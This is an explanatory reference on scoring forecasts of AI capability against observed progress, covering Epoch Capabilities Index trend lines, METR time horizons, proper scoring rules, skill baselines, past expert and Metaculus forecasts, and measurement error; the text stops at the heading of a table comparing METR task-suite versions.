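# How forecasts of AI capability are scored against short periods of observed progress

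## What is forecast, what is observed, and how the two are matched

A forecast of AI capability is a prediction of how well AI systems will perform on a test at a future date, or of when they will reach a given level. Researchers make such forecasts by extending past trends, building statistical models, polling experts and developing scenarios. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what AI systems later did, and so far there has been little chance to do that. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts (those whose outcome is known) among the field's main weaknesses.

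A small example raises most of the problems. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single number for each model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, lists seven models from the following year that each scored higher than every earlier model. Suppose two forecasters had each drawn a straight line from GPT-5's score at its release, one rising 10 points a year and the other 16. The calculations below are this reference's own.

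| Model | Release date | Observed ECI | Slow line | Fast line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 151.7 | 152.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 152.8 | 154.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.5 | 155.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 155.0 | 158.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 155.8 | 159.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 157.1 | 161.4 |
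| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 158.4 | 163.4 |

As of February, the slow line had been closer for three of the four models. By June the fast line was more accurate overall, with an average miss of 1.1 points against 2.3 for the slow line. No model in the table set a new record for the rest of the year. On the anniversary, 7 August 2026, the best score was still 162.5, while the slow line had reached 160 and the fast line 166, so the slow line was closer that day. Which line was more accurate depends on whether they were forecasts of the next record-setting model's score or of the best score available on a given day.

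### What forecasters try to predict

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. No model can score above 100%, so progress that looks steady in the middle of the range has to flatten near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

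C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%. With α = 1, four successive one-unit increases in C raise the score from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points (calculated for this reference from the formula). Misjudging capability by one unit therefore causes a large error in the forecast score near 50% but a small one near 100%. Actual benchmark scores can have a narrower range than 0% to 100%. Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and faulty questions can keep the top score below 100%.

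A benchmark score also depends on how the test is run. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems. They used a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. If a forecast of "the score on SWE-bench" leaves out the scaffold, either number could count as the outcome. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, therefore wants forecasters to state the benchmark version, the exact model and scaffold, the judge and the computing budget along with the number.

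The ECI comes from fitting the S-curve to many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues give each model one capability and each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, then search for the values that best reproduce all the published scores (in their paper, 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks). Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point, since adding the same constant to every capability C and every difficulty D changes no predicted score. It doesn't determine the size of the unit either. Epoch AI fixed both for the public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

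An error of 3 ECI points is meaningful only in comparison with other differences on the scale. For example, 20 points separate two models released in June 2024 and August 2025. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so an old model's score can shift slightly.

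The time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in units of human working time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes it and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons refer to how long people take, and the agent typically works several times faster on the tasks it completes.

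Analysts take logarithms of time horizons before they fit trends or score forecasts, because the horizons grow by multiples. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists values from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 1,440, or about ten and a half doublings. On a linear axis, every model before 2025 would appear close to zero. On the log scale, a forecast of 6 hours against an outcome of 12 is off by one doubling, the same error as a forecast of 2 minutes against an outcome of 4.

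Those two errors may not deserve equal weight. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The task set also changes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

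### Where the forecasts come from

The simplest method fits a curve to past scores, with the release date as the only input, and extends it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight such curves. The simplest is a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time in years. The most extreme is a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which rises to infinity as t approaches the date t₀. Curves between these two, including a quadratic and an exponential, bend upward more gently than the hyperbola. For the time horizon, y is a logarithm, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at a steady rate, and an exponential means that it doubles faster and faster.

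Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a model's release date works as a stand-in for both better algorithms and larger training runs. The date is also public, even when the developer keeps the computing budget secret.

Pimpale and colleagues prefer a two-step method based on a general measure of ability, the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. They first fit a straight line from release date to rating, Elo = c × date + d, using only the leading models. They then fit an S-curve from rating to benchmark score, score = σ(e × Elo + f), using all the models they have, because they expect strong and weak models to follow the same relation. The method goes through Elo because a new benchmark may have only a handful of results, while the ratings draw on hundreds of thousands of user votes and have no ceiling. The drawback is that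 an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool will have changed by the time a future model arrives.

Expert panels forecast by judgement instead of a formula. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. Panelists may draw on anything they know, including published trend lines, so agreement between a panel and a fitted curve is weaker confirmation than it looks.

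Structural models are meant to represent the causes of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues name Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff framework among the influential ones. It uses spending on computing power and improvements in algorithms to calculate what share of human tasks AI could perform, and that automation then speeds up further research. Scenarios use much the same ingredients but present them as a single dated sequence of events. Both usually forecast outcomes years away, so a test within a year or two has to rely on whatever intermediate quantities they include.

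### Dates, lead times and the form of a forecast

Every forecast has an origin, the cutoff date for the data it may use. The lead time is the time from the origin to an outcome. The evaluation window is the period whose observed outcomes are used to score the forecast. For the two lines, the origin is 7 August 2025, the evaluation window is the next 12 months, and the seven outcomes have lead times of 61 to 306 days. The lines are 1 point apart at 61 days and 5 points apart at 306 days, so the first few models' results provide little evidence for choosing between them.

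A forecast's origin is easy to confuse with the date of its last data point. Epoch AI fitted its current ECI trend to data it accessed on 1 September 2026 and extended the line to 1 January 2027, a lead time of 122 days. The last model in the fit dates from 9 June, 206 days before the line ends. The lead time still starts on 1 September because the analysts also had the summer's releases available. None of those set a record, which is informative even though it added no point to the fit.

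A forward forecast is published before anyone knows the outcome. Pimpale and colleagues made one in February 2025 for benchmark scores in January 2026. Their paper also includes a backtest, in which they fitted each forecasting method to older models only and scored it on newer ones. A backtest gives results immediately and can test forecasts from many past dates, but the analyst has to deliberately exclude information that became available later. When Pimpale and colleagues tested an ability measure computed from several benchmarks, they recomputed it for each past date using only the scores available by then.

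Backtests still involve some hindsight. Ho and colleagues started one backtest in September 2024 because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about to appear. They acknowledge that this start date was about as unfavourable to the trend as they could choose. Researchers cannot backtest a panel of experts, because hindsight would affect experts' answers if they were asked today what they would have said in 2023. A panel's record therefore consists of forecasts made in advance, and it grows only as time passes.

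Forecasts also differ in how much they commit to. A point forecast is a single value. An interval gives a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. A full probability distribution gives the probability of every possible range. Epoch AI's trend supplies all three for 1 January 2027: a trend value of 169.95, a 90% prediction interval from 166.23 to 176.37, and the distribution behind them,

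F(y | t) = (1/N) Σ F_ν((y − a − bt)/s).

F(y | t) is the probability that the score at date t is below y. Epoch AI resamples the index N = 500 times. For each version, it fits a line with intercept a and slope b and measures s, the typical scatter of the record-setting models around that line. It then uses Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails for small samples, to calculate the probability of a score below y from these values. The distribution's parameter ν depends on the number of models in the fit. F is the average of the 500 probabilities. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of F, which is from 3.7 points below the trend value to 6.4 above it, so rounding it to "170 plus or minus 5" would change the forecast.

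Epoch AI describes the interval as a prediction for the next model on the frontier. If no record-setting model comes out around 1 January, there is no suitable result to score that day's forecast against, and an analyst who uses the best older model instead is testing something slightly different.

Some forecasters predict the date when AI will reach a given level of capability, rather than the level it will reach by a given date. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, publish distributions for when agents will reach a 90% success rate on SWE-bench Verified. When the trend is a rising line, either kind of forecast converts easily to the other. Epoch AI's trend rises about 14.2 ECI points a year, so an error of one point corresponds to about 26 days (calculated for this reference from the published trend values). Someone can score a predicted level on its target date, but may have to wait until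 the event happens to score a predicted date.

### Which models count

Epoch AI's table contains 72 models released in the year after GPT-5, and only the seven listed above count there as record-setting (a tally made for this reference). One reason to leave out the other 65 is that many are small, cheap versions, whose scores reflect a developer's product range more than the field's progress. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, came out twelve days after GPT-5.4 Pro and scores 12 points lower. Pimpale and colleagues add that the best available system determines what AI can automate at a given time and is the most likely source of new risks.

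Which models count as records depends on the definition. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI counts a model as a record if it scores strictly higher than all previous releases. Pimpale and colleagues place a model on the frontier if no other model has both a lower input value and a higher score. With release date as the input, the two rules can differ when models come out on the same day. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each beat every earlier model but came out on the same day as a stronger Pro version. Epoch AI's table lists them among the other releases, while the rule of Pimpale and colleagues would put them on the frontier and give the year ten outcomes. With training compute as the input, an efficient small model could also join the frontier.

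Epoch AI also tries other ways of matching forecasts to outcomes. One keeps only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another carries the best score forward each day, which favoured the slow line on 7 August 2026, when the record was two months old. A third draws straight lines between successive records to get a value for each day. This removes the flat stretches, but it can't give values after 9 June until there is a new record. The two daily methods turn seven releases into hundreds of values without adding any new model tests.

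Time horizon measurements are even scarcer. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and does not promise to cover every release. In the summer of 2026, its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as not yet having a value. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, 26 had a time horizon. Frontier models are few even in a larger collection. Pimpale and colleagues began with 38 models and six benchmarks, divided the models by release date into four groups, and scored their full methods only on frontier models. They had to skip any test group that contained no frontier model, and they warn that errors computed from so few points are likely to be noisy.

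## Scoring one forecast against one outcome

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Statisticians disagree on whether a higher number should mean a better or a worse forecast. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats the score as a reward, so higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats it as a penalty, as most recent work does. Lower is better for every score below, except those of the public forecasting website Metaculus. Worked figures without a named source are this report's calculations.

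### Errors of a single number

For a point forecast f and an outcome y, the absolute error is |f − y| and the squared error is (f − y)². The root mean square error over n outcomes is

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²].

Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight. The slow ECI line in the previous section missed by 4.6 points in April 2026 and by 4.1 in June. Those two misses make up 54% of its total absolute error but 73% of its total squared error. Its RMSE is 2.7 points and its mean absolute error is 2.3. The fast line has an RMSE of 1.3 points and a mean absolute error of 1.1.

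The choice of error measure also affects which number a forecaster should report. Suppose someone thinks a model's time horizon is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 24 hours. The median, 8 hours, gives the lowest expected absolute error, while the mean, 12 hours, gives the lowest expected squared error. If a survey asks for a "best guess" without naming the error measure, some respondents will give their median and others their mean.

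### Scoring probabilities

Some forecasts give the probability p that an event will happen, for example that an AI system will pass a certain test by a certain date. Let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

Brier = (p − y)².

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, in 1950. The proof that he found one is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

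q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the reported probability p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. Reporting any probability other than the one the forecaster believes therefore raises the expected penalty, which makes the rule proper. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.16 from reporting 80%, 0.17 from reporting 90% and 0.20 from reporting 100%.

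Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the penalty were |p − y|, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q would expect a penalty of q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above one half, that penalty keeps falling as the reported probability p rises, so a forecaster who believes 80% should report 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example with a die, for a rule that credits forecasters with the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who honestly gives a six a 17% chance averages 0.72, while someone who claims 5% gets a better average of 0.80.

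The log score is −ln(p), where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If the event fails to happen, a forecast of 99% has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score rises to 6.9. At 100%, the log score is infinite. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. The organisers of a US influenza forecasting challenge capped the log score instead, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) points out that the capped score is no longer proper.

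Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster gave probabilities of 99% and 2% to what actually happened on two questions, and another gave 30% to each. The first has the better average Brier score (0.48 against 0.49), but the second has the better average log score (1.2 against 2.0). Waghmare and Ziegel note that when forecasters are imperfect, such differences in ranking can persist even with unlimited data, so whoever runs the comparison has to choose a score that suits its purpose.

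Reporting one's true belief also gives the best score only on average. On Metaculus's main scale, where higher is better, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80% scores +68 if it happens. Reporting 99% would score +99 if the event happened and −564 if it didn't, for an expected score of −34, compared with +28 for the honest report. With only one outcome, however, the exaggerated forecast will usually score higher.

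### Scoring intervals and distributions

A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. If a forecaster's 90% quantile for a time horizon is 10 hours, they see a 90% chance of an outcome below 10 hours. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, for a quantile q at level τ is

L(q, y) = τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it.

At the 90% level, the penalty is 0.9 for each hour the outcome is above the reported quantile and 0.1 for each hour it is below. At any level τ, raising the reported quantile q slightly reduces the penalty by τ per hour if the outcome is above q and increases it by 1 − τ per hour if the outcome is below. The expected reduction and increase are equal when the chance of an outcome below q is exactly τ, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the quantile they actually believe.

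A central interval from l to u is a pair of quantiles. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The interval score equals the sum of the two quantile losses multiplied by 2/α. The multiplier is 10 for an 80% interval and 20 for a 90% interval, so a miss of the same size adds more to the score when the stated confidence is higher. For Epoch AI's 90% interval of 166.23 to 176.37, any outcome inside would score 10.1, the interval's width. An outcome of 178, which is 1.63 above the interval, would score 10.1 + 20 × 1.63 = 42.7.

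For example, suppose forecaster A gives an 80% interval of 2.5 to 10 hours for a time horizon, and forecaster B gives 1.25 to 20 hours. A's interval is 2 doublings wide and B's is 4. The outcome is 12 hours, which is inside B's interval but log₂(12/10) = 0.263 doublings above the top of A's.

A: 2 + 10 × 0.263 = 4.63

B: 4 + 0 = 4.00

B wins. Had the outcome been 8 hours, A would have won with a score of 2 against B's 4. A would also have won at 11 hours, with 3.4 against 4, even though 11 hours is outside A's interval. A narrow interval that misses slightly can still beat a wide one that contains the outcome. The two forecasts tie when the outcome misses A's interval by 0.2 doublings, which happens at about 2.2 and 11.5 hours.

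The interval score ignores where inside the interval the outcome falls. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the squared difference between the two is a Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most x?", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. The result is in the same units as the outcome. If the forecast is a single value, the result is the absolute error.

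For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, no integration is needed. With z = (y − μ)/σ, a formula that Gneiting gives is equivalent to

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ is the area to the left of z.

Suppose A and B both had normal distributions in mind on the scale of doublings, centred on 5 hours. Their intervals then imply standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.56 doublings. The log score for a continuous outcome is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the forecast's probability density at the outcome.

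| Outcome | Interval score, A | Interval score, B | Log score, A | Log score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10 hours | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.49 | 1.57 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 12 hours | 4.63 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

For an outcome of 10 hours, A scores better than B on the interval score and the log score but worse on the CRPS. The log score depends only on the density at exactly 10 hours, where A's is slightly higher. The CRPS also depends on how much probability the forecast placed nearby, and B gave outcomes above 10 hours a 26% chance, while A gave them 10%.

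Bracher and colleagues discuss a starker case, in which the observed count is 190 and two forecasts had means of 60 and 80, the
second with a narrower spread. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better log score, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less implausible, but the one centred on 80 gets the better distance-based score. If the count were hospital beds, they argue, the forecast of 80 would have been more useful, since its pessimistic scenario was 128 beds, compared with 118 for the other forecast. They concede that the log score may be more appropriate where a single badly misguided forecast would be very harmful.

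Their distance-based score is the weighted interval score, designed for forecasters who publish a median m and K intervals instead of a full distribution:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½).

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States asked teams for a median and 11 intervals. With that many intervals, the weighted interval score is close to the CRPS.

### Hours or doublings, points or log-odds

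The scores for A and B above are in doublings, and scoring in hours instead can change which forecast wins. Suppose the outcome had been 2 hours. In hours, A's interval is 7.5 wide and misses the outcome by 0.5, so A scores 12.5. B's interval is 18.75 wide and contains the outcome, so B scores 18.75, and A wins with the lower score. In doublings, A misses by 0.32 and scores 5.2, while B scores 4.0 and wins.

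The scale also affects how the score treats errors about the pace of progress. Say the time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles three times in a year, to 8 hours. One forecaster expected two doublings (4 hours) and another expected four (16 hours). Both are off by one doubling, but in hours the second forecaster's error is twice the first's. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) derives this asymmetry for epidemics, which also grow by multiples, and shows that the error in the logarithm equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the lead time. Someone judging whether a forecaster got the pace of AI progress right should therefore score time horizons in doublings.

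Averages depend on the scale even more than single scores do. Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models' COVID-19 forecasts for 32 European locations after taking logarithms. The models mostly ranked the same on any single forecast, but their ranking by average score changed considerably. Missed peaks dominated the averages when scores used raw case counts, while failing to predict a rise from low numbers counted for more when they used logarithms.

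The log score is an exception. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same in hours as in doublings, because the conversion divides both their densities at the outcome by the same number.

For benchmarks, log-odds are the natural alternative to percentage points. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)). On the S-curve that Ho and colleagues fit, they equal α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, so an error in log-odds is proportional to an error in capability. A forecast of 50% against an outcome of 60% and a forecast of 85% against an outcome of 95% both miss by 10 points, but the first misses by 0.41 in log-odds and the second by 1.21. The choice of scale can also change which of two forecasts is closer. If a model scores 95%, a forecast of 99% is closer in points than a forecast of 88% (4 against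 7), but further away in log-odds (1.65 against 0.95).

Log-odds magnify small differences between scores near the top of a benchmark. On a test with 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 correct answers adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50 to 51 adds 0.04. One faulty question can therefore decide the comparison, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds. Percentage points are safer in this range, though they make almost any forecast of a nearly solved benchmark look accurate.

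The right scale depends on the purpose. A company deciding which jobs to give an AI agent may care about errors in hours, while someone testing whether progress has sped up needs errors in doublings. Bosse and colleagues say the choice of scale can't depend on the outcome, which generally rules out dividing each error by the observed value. They also say the analyst has to convert the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. Taking the logarithm of finished scores instead makes the scoring rule improper, and in their simulation it gave overconfident forecasts the best scores.

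### Skill against a plain baseline

An average miss of 2.3 ECI points could be good or poor, depending on how hard the year was to forecast. Skill is improvement on a simple baseline that anyone could have produced. For a penalty with a best possible value of zero,

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score)/(baseline's average score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has negative skill.

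The simplest baseline is a forecast that the ECI would stay at GPT-5's score of 150, which misses the seven record-setting models by 6.8 points on average. Against this baseline, the slow line has a skill of 0.66 and the fast line 0.84. A forecast of no progress is easy to beat, so a harder baseline extends the previous trend. The ECI rose 20 points in the 413 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, and GPT-5, or about 17.7 points a year. A line from GPT-5 at that pace misses by 1.8 points on average. Against this second baseline, the slow line has a skill of −0.24 and the fast line 0.39.

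So the slow line either reduces the error by two thirds or increases it by a quarter. A trend drawn through two models is crude, and its slope depends on the starting model, which is a good reason to choose the baseline before the outcomes are known.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score. For skill scores based on the Brier score, the benefit from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Bosse and colleagues describe using skill scores as established and largely unproblematic. Publishing a skill score alongside the two average scores used to calculate it lets readers check for themselves.

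Metaculus scores forecasts against a baseline. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. On a question about a quantity, the baseline is a flat distribution over the range of answers the question allows.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take until AI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being able to do it. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years later.

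The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore therefore used the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey and checked whether anyone had publicly done the task by 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met and estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

The experts' Brier score was 0.19. If they had placed every date later or earlier by a factor of 1.5, it would have been 0.26 or 0.27. (The post's summary gives 0.26 for later dates and 0.27 for earlier ones, but its detailed list reverses them.) Levermore concluded that the experts had done a fairly good job.

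He took a shortcut that makes the score easy to reconstruct. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted their forecast at 5.5 years as 10%, without interpolating. This leaves 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%. Five of the 10% events happened, and so did the 90% event:

(5 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.01)/32 = 0.19.

Changing one verdict on a 10% forecast moves the average Brier score by 0.025. Readers disputed several verdicts, and within days Levermore had reversed two of them. He had counted beating the best humans at StarCraft as achieved, but DeepMind's AlphaStar had outplayed only 99.8% of players, not the champions. That reversal didn't affect the score, because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. He also decided that AI could concisely explain its own game play. The experts had given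 that a 10% chance, so their average score rose to 0.21.

Other disagreements were about wording. The Python task described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Critics objected that language models had seen plenty of sorting code in training. Levermore replied that "given" referred to the instructions for the task, so he still counted the milestone as achieved. One reader counted translation at the level of a bilingual person as achieved after trying ChatGPT. Levermore didn't, partly because bilingual friends thought they were still better at translating web pages. He left out the high-school essay because Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which probably met the standard, had come out too late. Including it would have raised the score to 0.24. The experts had also expected AI to beat people at Angry Birds by then. It hadn't, possibly only because no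 laboratory had seriously tried.

The result looks weaker against a flat baseline. Nine expected successes out of 32 is 28%, and forecasting 28% for every task would have scored 0.216. Relative to that baseline, the experts' skill was 0.13 with the first set of verdicts and 0.02 with the revised set. Levermore instead shuffled the experts' forecasts among the tasks at random, and one shuffle scored 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But a shuffle is easier to beat than a flat 28% because it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. Levermore does estimate that his shortcuts worsened the experts' score by roughly 5–10%.

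### Metaculus's AI questions

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus, with cash prizes and 111 questions about AI progress. The questions covered outcomes between six months and more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy published an analysis that scored Metaculus's combined forecast as it stood when each question closed.

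The AI forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, on a scale where higher is better and a flat distribution scores zero. About 70% of them beat the flat distribution. They look poor next to the average of 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on Metaculus, but the analysis suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. Gneiting and Raftery caution against comparing scores from different sets of questions for this reason. The score also depends on the range that the question's author chose, because that range determines the flat distribution. Making the range ten times wider, without changing the forecast, adds 2.3 to the score in natural logarithms, which is more than the gap between the two averages.

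Forecasts on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus AI questions scored better. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists made these forecasts in late 2019 and early 2020, and their average score was 1.766 on the 11 resolved questions about quantities.

The tournament analysis also tested for bias by checking where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. The 69 questions together showed no sign of bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that result is also consistent with no bias. (Calibration across many forecasts is also discussed in *Comparing the spread of forecasts with the outcome*.)

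According to the analysis, AI may improve faster on tests than people expect and affect the world more slowly, but some of the questions may not have measured AI progress at all. Several of the computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

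## Errors and revisions in the observed values

Most outcomes in AI forecasting are estimates, and some change after publication, but every score described so far treats the outcome as a known number. For example, METR estimates the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Forecasts of 200 and 600 minutes are both compatible with that measurement.

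Costa writes a benchmark result as an equation. With some of his subscripts left out, it is

Y = h_v(θ; p, r, j) + ε.

Y is the published value, θ is the system's actual capability, and the function h_v turns capability into a score on version v of the benchmark. The letters p, r and j stand for the agent set-up, the computing budget and the judge, and ε is random error. Y can mislead about θ for four reasons. The random error may be large (sampling error). The publisher may change the tasks or the calculation behind h_v (revision). The function may be flat for very capable systems, so that better systems score no higher (a ceiling). Two teams may also choose different set-ups, budgets or judges.

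### Sampling error

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon using tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST and 66 new, shorter tasks. Other tasks of the same general kind would have given somewhat different horizons. METR estimates the size of this difference with a bootstrap. It randomly redraws task families (groups of similar tasks), tasks and runs from the ones it has, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon each time. The spread of the results gives the horizon's confidence interval.

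The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.1 doublings wide. If the errors are roughly normal on that scale, their standard deviation is 0.54 doublings (calculated for this reference, as are the conversions below). Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, so the interval covers roughly nine months of progress. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress. He quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

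Measured horizons are noisy partly because few tasks are close to a leading model's horizon. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's measured horizon. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because an AI that solves a task once usually solves it every time. Drew Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures if repeated runs were independent, but the actual figure is 83%.

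The human completion times are also estimates. About four people typically attempt each task, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty when recalculating the horizons, and the horizons' intervals widened by 14%. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

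The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, the horizons are too short by that factor as well, but the growth rate is unchanged. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore safer to score than a forecast that some model will reach a horizon of 8 hours. According to ErnestScribbler, though, the error would vary with task length and could change the doubling time if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. The public data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

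### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, bringing the total to 228. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Seven models in its comparison have a value under both versions.

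| Model | Version 1.0, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change in doublings (calculated for this reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
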